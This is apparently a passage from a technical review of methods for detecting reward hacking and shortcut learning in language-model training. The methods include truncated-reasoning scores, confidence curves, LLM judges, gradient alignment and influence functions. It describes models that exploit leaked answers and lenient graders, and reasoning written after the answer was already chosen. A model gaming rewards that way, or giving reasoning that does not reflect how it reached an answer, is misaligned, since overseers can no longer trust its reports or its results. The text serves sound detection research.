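Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, change the tasks themselves. They first show how much a model can gain from training on image questions without the images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on geometry problems, once with the real diagrams and once with a plain gray canvas in place of each diagram. When they tested both models with real diagrams, the model trained on diagrams had gained 23.8 percentage points and the model trained on gray canvases had gained 12.5. For a 7-billion-parameter model, gray-canvas training produced 78% of the gain from training with real diagrams.

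The model trained on gray canvases still relied on diagrams at test time. Without any image, its gain shrank to 3.2 points. So a partial-input test after training can show that a model depends on the image, but not that it learned to use the image by training on images. Ye and colleagues had to train a second model without them to find that out.

Their design rule, visual resolvability, requires that the image be necessary for a correct answer and that the task be learnable. To measure both, they sample 16 answers per problem with the image and 16 without. The difference in success rates measures necessity, much like the D of Li and colleagues. A problem counts as learnable if some answers with the image are right and some are wrong, since GRPO otherwise gets no signal from correctness.

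They then built problems to fit the rule. Each shows labelled points in a coordinate plot and asks a question such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" In one plot this is point K8 at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. A twin plot moves K8 to (6, −1), which changes the answer to 6, but the question is word for word the same. A model that ignores the image and always gives its most likely answer can't be right on both. This holds after training as well as before, which is exactly where the blind filter failed. (Some pairs change the picture without changing the answer, to teach the model to ignore irrelevant differences.)

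The training set had 2,880 prompts with 8 or 12 points per plot, and the main test used plots with 20. In a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy at finding a point from its description, which the researchers call "discovery", rose from 0.425 to 0.740 after 30 training steps and to 0.875 after 100. With a gray canvas in place of the test image, accuracy was zero at every checkpoint they tested. In each of four runs, a model trained for 30 steps on gray canvases and then tested with real images gained essentially nothing.

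In another comparison, the researchers put a shortcut back in by adding a caption to each training prompt from which the model could read the answer. They kept the images, questions and reward the same. The model earned almost full reward, and after 30 steps it answered 0.97 to 0.99 of the training questions correctly. When it was tested with the image alone, its discovery accuracy had risen by 0.120, compared with 0.323 for training without captions. The caption therefore removed nearly two thirds of the gain. This is strong evidence that a shortcut can displace the skill, because only the prompt text differed.

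Training on the plots alone lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary image questions from 0.509 to 0.419. Training on a mixture of one third plots and two thirds ordinary questions kept that accuracy at 0.519 and still achieved more than 80% of the gain in discovery. Each mixture was tested in a single training run of 30 steps.

Ye and colleagues used their measurements to describe the data and did not filter or reweight anything. Their results support building or adding problems that need the image, but do not show that removing low-scoring problems from an existing set would work as well. The plots are also unusually easy to control, and it is much harder to change one fact in a natural photograph while keeping everything else the same.

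### Editing what should not matter

A written answer can't be split up the way an input with a question and an image can, and many suspected shortcuts, such as length or confident wording, run through the whole answer. Developers can instead alter the answer's surface features and keep its content. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models, which score answers and can supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

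A reward model learns from preference pairs. For a prompt x with a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it computes the margin

m = R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)

and the usual loss, −log σ(m), becomes smaller as the margin grows (σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1). If the chosen answers in the training data tend to be longer or have more headings, the model can increase the margin by rewarding length and headings.

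Liu and colleagues edit only the chosen answer. Fixed rules remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition, replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones, and shorten the answer if it is much longer than the rejected one. Edited solutions in mathematics and code must keep all their numbers. An edited answer must also share at least 85% of its tokens with the original in mathematics, 75% in code, and 55% elsewhere.

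The current reward model then scores the edited versions. If m′ is the margin with an edited answer, the sensitivity of the pair is

s = average of |m − m′| + μ × share of edits with m′ < 0

The second term adds a penalty, with strength μ, when an edit reverses the preference. The sensitivity determines the weight of the pair in the loss:

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Suppose the original margin is 0.8 and two edits change it to 0.6 and −0.1. The average shift is 0.55, and one of the two edits reverses the preference. If μ is 0.5, s is 0.80 and the pair keeps a fifth of its full weight. If the only edit had changed the margin to 0.75, the weight would be 0.95. A pair for which the rules produce no valid edit keeps its full weight, so shortcuts the rules don't cover do not reduce a pair's weight.

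The formula depends on the scale of the rewards. For example, a pair whose margin falls from 5.0 to 3.5 receives the minimum weight of 0.1, even though the chosen answer still scores well above the rejected one.

Liu and colleagues trained two reward models on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and tested them on RM-Bench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better answer higher. In its hard questions, style is a poor guide to quality.

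| RM-Bench accuracy | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, usual loss | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, usual loss | 90.3% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

The gains were largest on the hard questions, as one would expect if the method reduces reliance on style. They were smaller on two other benchmarks, and the larger model gained only 0.1 points on one of these. The experiments tested only the reward model, so they do not show whether a language model trained against it would produce better answers or exploit its other weaknesses.

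The edited answers were more useful for measurement than for training. When Liu and colleagues also trained the reward model to prefer the edited answer over the rejected one, its overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.1% to between 71.8% and 72.6%, depending on the weight of the extra loss.

The timing of the sensitivity calculation made a larger difference. DynaCF recalculates the sensitivities throughout training, after a short initial phase with the usual loss. When they were calculated only once, before training, Qwen3-4B reached 66.4%, below the 69.0% it reached without any reweighting. Calculating them once after the initial phase gave 67.7%, and regular updates gave between 70.6% and 72.6%, with more frequent updates doing better. Liu and colleagues explain that before training, the model has not yet formed the preferences that the score is supposed to measure. The failure of the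 blind filter can be explained in much the same way.

Li and colleagues found a similar drift in their image problems. About 5,000 met their criteria at the start of reinforcement learning, and the number fell as training went on. In preliminary runs, reselecting from the whole dataset after the first and third epochs improved the results, but they left this out of the final method because rescoring it took too much computation.

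## Indicators from the reasoning trace

Tests on the input need something to remove or edit, but other indicators leave the prompt unchanged and cut the model's reasoning short. A model that copies its answer from the problem number can give that answer long before its written steps reach it. In the horse problem, such a model would probably answer 0 even if we interrupted it after the first sentence, while a model that works out the answer would need most of its steps.

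When Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained models with and without leaked answers, the models differed in how much of the reasoning trace they needed before they could earn the reward. Trace length changed in similar ways in both. Length does not reveal whether a model is relying on a leaked answer, because the model can write a long calculation around an answer it already has.

### TRACE

Wang, Joshi and colleagues turned this difference into a score called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). It builds on early answering, which Lanham and colleagues used in 2023 to test how far a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. TRACE scores each response separately:

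1. Let the model respond in full, and keep the response if it earns the reward.
2. Cut the reasoning at several fractions of its length.
3. At each cut, end the reasoning and make the model answer at once. In mathematics, sample five answers and record the share that earn the reward. In programming, generate one program and record the share of tests it passes, or 1 if it exploits the faulty grader.
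4. Plot these values against the fraction of the trace used. The area under the curve is the score.

Suppose two traces end in the same correct answer. In the first, the forced answers become correct 10% of the way through and stay correct, so the area is 0.9. In the second, they become correct only at 80%, so the area is 0.2.

The cutoff is the model's average score before training. If that average is 0.3, TRACE flags the trace that scores 0.9 and passes the one that scores 0.2. TRACE uses this cutoff because the model earns rewards mostly on the easiest problems before training. If it needs even less of its trace on harder problems after training, it is probably earning those rewards through something other than skill.

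TRACE scores forced answers with the proxy reward and does not require them to match the final answer. When the grader accepts any negative number, the model may give a different negative number at every cut and still earn the reward each time, so the score is high. A comparison with the answer key would not detect this.

In one test, Wang, Joshi and colleagues gave problems with and without a leak to a 3-billion-parameter model trained on leaked answers. TRACE reached an F1 close to 1.0 in mathematics and about 0.6 in programming, compared with about 0.7 in mathematics and less than 0.1 in programming for a language model that read the traces. However, the genuine group included traces from prompts without a leak, so the task was partly to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

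Wang, Pham and colleagues, whose team includes TRACE's first author, obtained weaker results with TRACE early in training. On mathematics problems with leaked answers, it reached an F1 of at most 0.53 before copying became dominant. Flagging every trace would give the same F1 if 36% of the traces were shortcuts. This seriously limits TRACE's use for sample selection, because a filter is most useful while there are still plenty of genuine traces to keep.

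TRACE also works only when the model produces a reasoning trace to truncate. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the grader that rewarded the word "else" learned to skip reasoning altogether, so Wang, Joshi and colleagues had to exclude it from the comparison.

They also tried to use TRACE to find an unknown shortcut. They sorted responses into two clusters by TRACE score alone and asked a language model to compare the texts. The model correctly identified the shortcut as the number in front of the problem. But they had already told the model in the prompt that hacking cases "typically have hints at the beginning of questions/prompts", so this is weak evidence that the method can discover a shortcut nobody suspects.

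### Measuring premature commitment

TRACE needs the grader at every cut and several sampled answers per cut. Zhang and colleagues replace both with a measure of the model's confidence. After each reasoning step, they insert the marker that opens the final answer and look at the probabilities the model assigns to the next token:

confidence = Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary and is the negative of the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. The confidence is −2.30 if ten digits are equally likely, and −0.13 if one digit has a probability of 0.97 and another 0.03. As with TRACE, the indicator is the area under the curve, and a high value means that the model became confident early.

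The formula covers only the first token of the answer. A model therefore counts as committed if it assigns high probability to an answer starting with 1, even if it has not computed the remaining digits. It also counts as committed if it assigns high probability to one answer early on and later corrects it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the measure on three kinds of shortcut. In the first, an implicit hint, they trained models with GRPO on problems preceded by an index number that was the answer. In the second, a biased reward, the mathematics grader also accepted every multiple of 5, and the programming grader accepted every answer that contained a "2". In the third, an explicit hint, they did no training, and the prompt stated that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain value, which was always correct.

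The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut trace scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. Unlike F1, it does not depend on how common shortcuts are. The GPT-4o judge has no AUROC because it outputs a verdict without a score.

| Task and shortcut | AUROC, TRACE | AUROC, confidence | F1, TRACE | F1, confidence | F1, judge |
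|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, explicit hint | 0.702 | 0.784 | 0.658 | 0.732 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics, implicit hint | 0.923 | 0.874 | 0.902 | 0.904 | 0.622 |
| Mathematics, biased reward | 0.941 | 0.928 | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.602 |
| Programming, explicit hint | 0.601 | 0.637 | 0.626 | 0.633 | 0.627 |
| Programming, implicit hint | 0.708 | 0.774 | 0.658 | 0.748 | 0.384 |
| Programming, biased reward | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.738 | 0.796 | 0.522 |

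(For the biased reward in mathematics, Zhang and colleagues elsewhere give the confidence measure an AUROC of 0.904.)

For the two shortcuts learned in training, the methods are about equally good in mathematics, and the confidence measure is better in programming. It is also faster, taking 0.35 seconds per mathematics problem compared with 3.82 for TRACE. Both F1 columns depend on cutoffs that Zhang and colleagues tuned on labelled validation data, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut would not have. Zhang and colleagues also confirm that detection is harder when a model has begun to use a shortcut but does not yet fully rely on it.

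Both methods do worst on the explicit hint. One likely reason is that the prompt states the answer openly. Even a model that is solving the problem properly can repeat it when interrupted, so an early answer doesn't show that the model used the hint. The disguised hint causes less of this problem. When Wang, Joshi and colleagues gave leaked prompts to a model trained on clean ones, it still needed most of its trace to earn the reward.

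Other ways of measuring confidence worked for some shortcuts and failed for others. The probability of the correct answer was an excellent signal for the implicit hint in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.947, but its AUROC was only 0.100 for the biased reward, because that model had learned to produce multiples of 5 rather than correct answers. The model's self-reported confidence did worse than chance in 8 of 12 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models understate their confidence when they take a shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the model was rating its partial reasoning, which may be poor in a shortcut trace.

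Zhang and colleagues did not use their indicator to select training data. They used it to detect shortcuts and to warn reward models about them. In a balanced set of genuine and shortcut responses, the share of accepted responses that were correct exceeded the share that were genuine by 9.4 percentage points in mathematics and 7.15 in programming. Adding a sentence to each flagged response, saying that it probably did not match the model's internal decision process, raised the genuine share. A plain warning worked better than one with a percentage. They did not train a language model against the warned reward models, so the effect on learning is unknown. (Wang, Pham and colleagues did select training data with TRACE, as a baseline in rejection fine-tuning.)

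### Asking a language model to judge the trace

The table above shows how poorly a language model can do at reading the trace and deciding whether the reasoning is genuine, though this approach seems simpler. GPT-4o may have been at a disadvantage, because the prompt that Zhang and colleagues print has a place for the response but not for the question, so the model may not have seen the hint.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues showed judges with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters both the question and the reasoning trace. The traces came from eight models that had learned a shortcut in mathematics. Larger judges did better, but going from 14 to 72 billion parameters helped little. Traces from stronger models were harder to classify because their reasoning read better.

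The judges were most successful when using the shortcut took some work. If the hint was a small calculation such as 3×3+3, the model had to write it out, and the 72-billion-parameter judge could detect it. A plain hint left no such evidence, so the judge relied mostly on logical errors. It can therefore flag a genuine attempt that contains a mistake and pass a copied answer whose reasoning has no obvious errors.

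Asking whether reasoning is genuine combines three questions: whether the steps are valid, whether they support the final answer, and whether they caused the model to give it. Responses from the two studies show how the answers to these questions can differ.

One problem was to count the ways a student can arrange seven books on a shelf under certain conditions. The prompt leaked the answer, 48. The model wrote that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 equals 48, but the product is 96. A judge that checks the arithmetic can catch this invalid step. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, check for errors of this kind.

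Another problem is to find the constant term of (1 + x²)(1 − 1/x)⁶. The model, trained with the grader that accepted multiples of 5, correctly found contributions of 1 and 15. It wrote that adding them gives the constant term, and then answered 15. Each step is valid, but together they lead to 16. A judge would catch this mismatch by comparing the last step with the answer, but could miss it if it only looked for faulty steps.

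A judge that reads only the response cannot detect the third case. The problem asks how many students take only mathematics in a class of 93, where 70 take mathematics, 54 take a foreign language and everyone takes at least one of them. When the answer was placed before the problem, the model worked out that 31 students take both, subtracted 31 from 70 and answered 39, which is valid reasoning. Without the answer in the prompt, the same model again worked out 39, but then chose 28 as the best fit among the "options", although the problem has none. So the model could derive the right answer and still not use it. Only this second response raises the suspicion that the working in the first did not determine its answer.

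A reader can check whether the steps in a reasoning trace are valid and lead to the answer, but determining whether those steps caused the answer requires an experiment, such as changing the hint or cutting the trace. The AR-LSAT judge described earlier cannot determine this either, because it would pass a sound argument written after the model had already chosen its answer.

### Easy problems also produce early answers

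A high score from cutting the trace short does not always indicate a shortcut, because a model may also answer early when the problem is easy.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) provides the clearest evidence because its experiments used no planted shortcut. They tested the large reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS on multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMLU-Redux, which largely tests factual recall, answers forced at the start of the trace already matched the final answer in most cases. On GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult graduate-level science questions, agreement started near chance and rose gradually as the reasoning progressed.

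They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activations. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux (about 41%), the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never fell below that. When asked what "New World Order" meant, for example, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe strongly favoured the same answer throughout. TRACE would probably give most of these traces a very high score if the answer was correct, so they would look suspicious even though there was no hint or faulty grader to exploit. Some of these early answers could come from memorised test questions, but the experiment does not separate memory of a question from knowledge of the subject.

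On MMLU-Redux, a judge reading the text recognised the answer much later than forced answers revealed it. This gap doesn't prove a shortcut either, since it appeared on questions the model already knew.

The effect also depends on the model. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probe could predict the answer earlier in larger models. A cutoff chosen on a small model would therefore wrongly flag more traces from a large one. Wang, Joshi and colleagues note that training can have a similar effect if it teaches the model to write long traces even for easy problems.

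An early answer that never changes does not show that the reasoning did nothing, because the model may have considered alternatives and returned to its original choice, as *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) points out. The study therefore tracks the probability of the final answer through the trace. In instruction-tuned models, this probability was mostly flat, but it moved more on hard questions such as those in GPQA. This fits the idea that difficulty as well as honesty determines when a model commits to an answer.

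Wang, Joshi and colleagues noticed that models trained on multiple-choice questions relied less on their written reasoning, probably because they guessed among the options. For these questions, the score cannot distinguish an early answer the model knew from one it guessed. On AR-LSAT, Wang, Pham and colleagues measured an F1 of about 0.6 for TRACE.

### Controls that separate ease from shortcuts

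The most direct control is to compare trace scores for the same problem with and without the suspected cue. If the trace scores 0.9 when the answer precedes the problem and 0.2 when the answer is removed, the difference of 0.7 suggests that the model is using the cue. If an easy problem scores 0.9 both times, the difference is 0 and there is no reason to flag it.

In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of comparison on 50 GSM8K problems with a 3-billion-parameter model. They gave the model each problem twice, once unchanged and once with the correct answer added as an open hint. Every 30 tokens, they made the model give five answers and compared these with its own final answer, a step that needed neither a grader nor the answer key. They recorded the point at which at least four of the five matched the final answer.

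The median point at which the model committed to an answer was 73% of the way through the trace without the hint and 3% with it. The model committed later without the hint in 43 of the 50 pairs. This was also true of 36 of the 40 problems that the model solved both times, so the result doesn't just reflect whether the answers were right or wrong. On some easy problems, the model committed early in both versions, which produced ties, as expected.

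Shen and colleagues found that the delay before the reasoning commits to an answer was informative. They had first expected to recognize honest reasoning by its moves away from the final answer and back again, but a measure of such reversals had an AUROC of 0.520, barely better than chance.

This was a small test, and the researchers call early commitment a reason for suspicion, not proof. They put the hint in the prompt rather than training the model to use hints. The hint also stayed in the prompt when they forced an answer, so the result has the same weakness as Zhang and colleagues' explicit hint.

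A developer who can remove the cue can also run the counterfactual test, which measures dependence on the cue more directly. The paired comparison is therefore more useful for checking an indicator than for screening data whose shortcut is unknown.

When the shortcut is unknown, the model before training is the more practical reference. TRACE already uses that model's average score, but a single average does not account for how difficult each problem is. Some of that model's traces will always score above the average, and many of these may come from easy problems. A stricter version would score each problem before and after training and flag it only if the score rose by a large amount. An easy problem that scored 0.9 both times would not be flagged.

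This assumes that honest learning does not itself make the model reach answers much earlier. Mathematics experiments by Wang, Joshi and colleagues offer some support for this. When they trained a model without shortcuts, its average TRACE score stayed flat with their usual algorithm and fell with GRPO. But they did not test per-problem cutoffs, and a model that learns to recall facts could behave differently.

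The comparison also fails if the model already used the shortcut before training, because the reference score is then too high. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest setting the cutoff on a small set of problems believed to be free of shortcuts, or using a percentile of the scores instead of the average, but they have not tested either option. The clean problems would also have to match the training data in difficulty, or the cutoff would again reflect how easy the problems are.

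## Indicators computed from gradients

An early answer can mean that the model used a leak or that the problem was easy. Some researchers therefore measure how the model would change if it trained on the sample. Training on a copied solution may strengthen different parts of the model than training on one worked out step by step, even if the two read alike.

The gradient of a sample is a list with one number for every parameter of the model. Each number gives the rate at which the sample's loss changes as that parameter increases, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction:

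g = ∇ loss(x, y), update = −η g

where η is the learning rate, a small positive number.

Imagine a model with only two parameters. One controls how strongly the number in front of a problem affects the answer, and the other controls how strongly the written working does. For a problem with a leaked answer, the update might be proportional to (4, 1), which mostly strengthens the link to the leak. For a set of problems without leaks, the average update might be proportional to (0, 1). Cosine similarity compares the two directions and ignores their lengths:

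cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

In this example, the cosine similarity between the two updates is 1/√17 ≈ 0.24. A value of 1 means that the updates point the same way, and 0 means that a small update on the leaked problem leaves the loss on the problems without leaks unchanged. A negative value means that the update would increase that loss. At 0.24, training on the leaked problem still reduces it slightly.

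Researchers compare a sample's gradient with the gradient of trusted data or with the gradients of other samples, because nobody can identify the parameter that handles the leak in a real model.

The length of the gradient, called its norm, is a simpler indicator. In *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient*, Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022) trained a classifier on biased data and then trained again, drawing each sample with a probability proportional to its gradient norm. This favours samples that contradict the shortcut, because a model that has learned the shortcut already has a low loss on the others. Cao and colleagues claim instead that shortcut samples produce strong gradients. Both can be right, since a shortcut sample may have a large gradient until the model learns the shortcut and a small one afterwards. The norm was of little use in the mathematics traces of Wang, Pham and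 colleagues. It averaged 0.23 for shortcut traces and 0.24 for genuine ones after 5 training steps, and 0.27 and 0.22 after 10.

### ShortcutScore

Cao and colleagues combine two properties of the gradient in an indicator for supervised fine-tuning, which they call ShortcutScore. The alignment A is the cosine similarity between the sample's gradient and the average gradient of a validation set that rewards genuine reasoning. The concentration R is the share of the gradient norm that comes from the final answer:

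R = sum of norms over answer tokens / sum of norms over answer and reasoning tokens

If R is high, training on the sample mostly teaches the model what to answer and little about how to get there. The score and the sample's weight in the loss are

S = α·max(0, τA − A) + β·max(0, R − τR)

weight = exp(−λS)

A sample's S is positive when its alignment A is below the threshold τA or its concentration R is above τR. Otherwise, S is zero and the sample keeps its full weight. Cao and colleagues set τA to 0.3, τR to 0.5, α and β to 1, and λ to 3. A sample with A = 0.1 and R = 0.7 misses each threshold by 0.2, so S is 0.4 and the weight is exp(−1.2) = 0.30.

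R also depends on how well the model already predicts the reasoning steps. Suppose a solution has 40 reasoning tokens with a norm of 0.1 each and two answer tokens with a norm of 2 each, so that R is 0.5. If the model learns to predict the steps better and their norms fall to 0.02, R rises to 0.83, although the solution is the same. The score can therefore penalise a sound solution because the model predicts its steps well.

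A smaller weight shrinks the update but doesn't change its direction. Cao and colleagues therefore add gradient surgery, which edits the gradient itself. When A is below τA, they subtract the component that lies along the validation gradient v:

g′ = g − γ (g·v / |v|²) v

In their main experiment, γ = 1, which removes the whole component. When R is above τR, they also multiply the answer tokens' contribution to the gradient by 1 − ρ (0.5 in that experiment).

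The subtraction removes a harmful component when A is negative, but it also applies when A is between 0 and 0.3, where the component along the validation gradient is helpful. In the two-parameter example, A is 0.24, and surgery turns the update (4, 1) into (4, 0). This deletes what the model would have learned from the sample about the working and leaves the effect of the leak intact. Yu and colleagues, who introduced gradient surgery in 2020 for training on several tasks at once, subtract a component only when the cosine is negative.

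This is not rare. Cao and colleagues report that the alignment of genuine samples is distributed symmetrically around zero, while that of shortcut samples tends to be negative. About half of the genuine samples would then have a positive alignment, mostly too small to exempt them from the surgery. They would also lose weight. At A = 0 with a low R, the weight is 0.41, compared with 0.22 for a shortcut sample at A = −0.2.

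### A test on three synthetic tasks

Cao and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with 3.2 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the 3-billion-parameter models in earlier examples. They built three tasks with 2,000 training samples each. The arithmetic task is to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first is at least 5. In the financial task, a company complies with a regulation if it has a high margin and low debt, and the shortcut is to look only at revenue. The causal task has a similar structure.

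Robustness is accuracy on test questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The table shows averages over the three tasks. The confidence filter removes samples on which the model is more than 90% confident after a short initial phase, and the influence filter removes samples that appear to harm validation performance.

| Method | Accuracy | Robustness | F1 for detecting shortcut samples |
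|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 68.8% | 19.4% | – |
| Confidence filter | 74.7% | 54.6% | 0.69 |
| Influence filter | 76.0% | 47.7% | – |
| ShortcutScore weights only | 75.2% | 40.1% | 0.85 |
| Gradient surgery only | 73.5% | 40.5% | 0.82 |
| Weights and surgery | 92.5% | 87.9% | 0.64 |

The full method has a large lead, but its weights, the only part that selects samples, gave less robustness on their own than either filter. Flagging every sample would give a detection F1 of 0.82 if the 70% of training samples that follow the shortcut rule count as shortcut samples. The weights alone score barely higher than that and the full method scores lower, so better detection can't explain the jump to 87.9%. Cao and colleagues attribute the jump to the combination of smaller weights and corrected directions.

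The validation set gives the method a strong advantage. All 500 of its samples follow the true rule, and the training set contains only about 600 such samples. A developer with 500 samples known to be free of the shortcut could train on them, but none of the eleven comparison methods does so.

Another doubt is that the experiment may partly test whether the method can find wrong labels, which is easier than finding the correctly labelled shortcut samples it was designed for. Cao and colleagues write that 70% of the training samples follow the shortcut rule and 30% the true rule, which seems to mean that the shortcut rule supplied the labels for the 70%. The pair 6 and 1 would then often be labelled "yes" because 6 is at least 5, even though the sum is 7. Where the two rules disagree, the shortcut's label would outnumber the true one by about seven to three, which would explain why ordinary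 SFT got only 3.2% of such arithmetic questions right.

Cao and colleagues chose λ, γ and ρ by searching over 80 combinations. The best combination has the same values as the main experiment, but in the search it reached only 87.6% accuracy and 74.2% robustness, with robustness 13.7 points lower than in the main experiment. The cause is unclear but could be variation between runs. Robustness also varies erratically with γ in the search, from 70.2% at 0.5 to 56.4% at 0.8 and 74.2% at 1.0. Cao and colleagues suspect a phase transition, but random variation would produce much the same pattern. They also ranked the settings partly by robustness, which is defined on the test set, so the chosen values may suit the test questions better than new ones.

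### Alignment with trusted problems in reinforcement learning

Gradient alignment on its own has better evidence behind it, though not from studies of shortcuts. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose problems during reinforcement learning. In each round, the model attempts a small set of trusted validation problems, and the researchers average the resulting GRPO gradients. They compute a gradient for each candidate problem in the same way, rank the candidates by cosine similarity to the average, and train on the best-aligned fraction (a quarter in their standard setting). They then repeat the calculation with the updated model.

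One experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, half of which were corrupted. Each attempt at a corrupted problem received a reward of 0 or 1 at random, regardless of its answer.

| Selection method | Corrupted problems selected at the start | Corrupted problems selected at step 100 | Test accuracy at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with trusted problems | 17.8% | 29.9% | 44.4% |
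| Similarity among training gradients | 33.5% | 47.5% | 39.1% |
| Random | 50.0% | 50.0% | 37.2% |
| Success rate closest to 50% | 81.8% | 87.1% | 15.2% |

Developers often prefer problems that the model solves about half the time. The last row shows that this rule can fail badly, because random rewards produce the same success rate.

Random rewards are easier to filter out than a shortcut would be, because they push the model in a different direction each time and their gradients don't align systematically with anything. A leaked answer or a faulty grader rewards the same behaviour repeatedly, and its gradient might well align positively with the trusted gradient, as in the two-parameter example.

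The method can also favour a shortcut if the validation data share it. Yang, Du and colleagues prove that, with rewards of 0 and 1 and some simplifications, the expected GRPO gradient points in the direction that increases expected accuracy, where an answer counts as accurate if the grader accepts it. If the grader of the validation problems accepted any negative number, the validation gradient would push the model towards writing minus signs, and training problems that teach it to do so would rank higher.

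A trusted set may not need to be large. In a separate experiment on selecting number puzzles from a mixed dataset, using 10 validation problems gave a test accuracy of 32.7%, compared with 34.0% for 100 problems and 10.4% for random selection. Yang, Du and colleagues also trained directly on the validation problems, a control missing from the ShortcutScore experiment. In their mathematics experiment, this raised accuracy on those problems more than alignment did, but the improvement did not carry over to the test problems.

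### Influence functions

Alignment describes one small training step. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate how the finished model would differ if a sample had slightly more weight throughout training. If v is the gradient of the loss on trusted data, the influence of a sample with gradient g is

influence = v · H⁻¹ g

A positive value predicts that giving the sample more weight would improve performance on the trusted data. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient of the training loss changes with the parameters. Without H, the formula reduces to the dot product used to compute the cosine.

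Multiplying by H⁻¹ can change whether a sample looks helpful or harmful. Suppose v is (1, 1) and g is (1, −0.5). Their dot product is 0.5, so the sample looks helpful. If the loss curves ten times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, H⁻¹ divides the first entry of g by 10. The influence becomes 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the sample looks harmful. H is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, but *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used approximations to scale the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

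Influence functions have helped expose a shortcut in natural language inference, where a classifier may predict that the premise implies the hypothesis just because the two share many words. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) examined sentences built to test for this shortcut. The training examples that most influenced the predictions, in either direction, tended to have high word overlap too. Such examples had less influence on predictions for 50 ordinary sentence pairs.

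Filtering by estimated influence has also worked for classifiers. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) removes training samples that appear to hurt accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as water birds photographed on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.9% to 87.2% on a bird image dataset and from 67.2% to 75.5% on MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset. These results required group labels for the validation data, which meant knowing the shortcut in advance. A version without group labels reached 81.0% worst-group accuracy on the bird images.

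Influence functions have a mixed record on language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating H⁻¹, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and parameter changes that do not always correspond to changes in behaviour. The last problem also affects ShortcutScore and every other gradient indicator.

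Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence scores to rank SFT samples by their effect on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they selected the top and bottom 2.5% of the data and retrained each model after deleting those samples or doubling their weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Replacing the responses in the same samples, while keeping the questions, had much larger effects than replacing responses in random samples.

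Luo and colleagues found the same contrast for refusing dangerous requests. Before any change, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, where higher is safer. Deleting the samples that supposedly weakened refusals lowered the score to 0.825, and so did deleting the samples that supposedly strengthened them. When they instead rewrote the second group to encourage compliance, the score fell to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for rewriting random samples. The ranking had therefore identified samples that affect refusals, even though deleting them had little effect. One possible reason is that many other samples teach the same behaviour and remain after 2.5% are removed.

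Other recent work has had more success with removal. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reports stronger reward models after filtering out noisy preference pairs. *Concept Influence* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely. Removing the samples with the highest influence scores substantially reduced the misalignment in every setting, though classical influence functions did worse than a variant that uses an internal representation of the unwanted trait. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) uses the model's activations instead of gradients to trace a harmful behaviour of OLMo 2, an open model, to particular preference pairs. Removing these pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, while swapping their better and worse answers reduced it by 78%, which again suggests that changing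 samples works better than deleting them.

None of these language model experiments targeted a reasoning shortcut, but Cao and colleagues tested an influence filter against such shortcuts. With the filter, robustness was 69.2% on the causal task but only 23.6% on the financial task, where ordinary SFT reached 28.6%.

### Gradient fingerprints

All of these methods except the simple norm need trusted data or an example of the behaviour in question. Wang, Pham and colleagues avoid this by comparing the gradients of the training samples with one another. Their method, GRIFT (short for Gradient Fingerprint), assumes that shortcut traces and genuine traces produce gradients that fall into two groups:

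1. Choose the five layers of the model where the internal representation changes most from one layer to the next.
2. Attach small LoRA adapters to these layers and freeze the rest of the model. For each prompt and response, compute the gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the adapters only.
3. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving the distances between samples. Scale the result to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
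4. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts each point in the cluster with the nearest centre.
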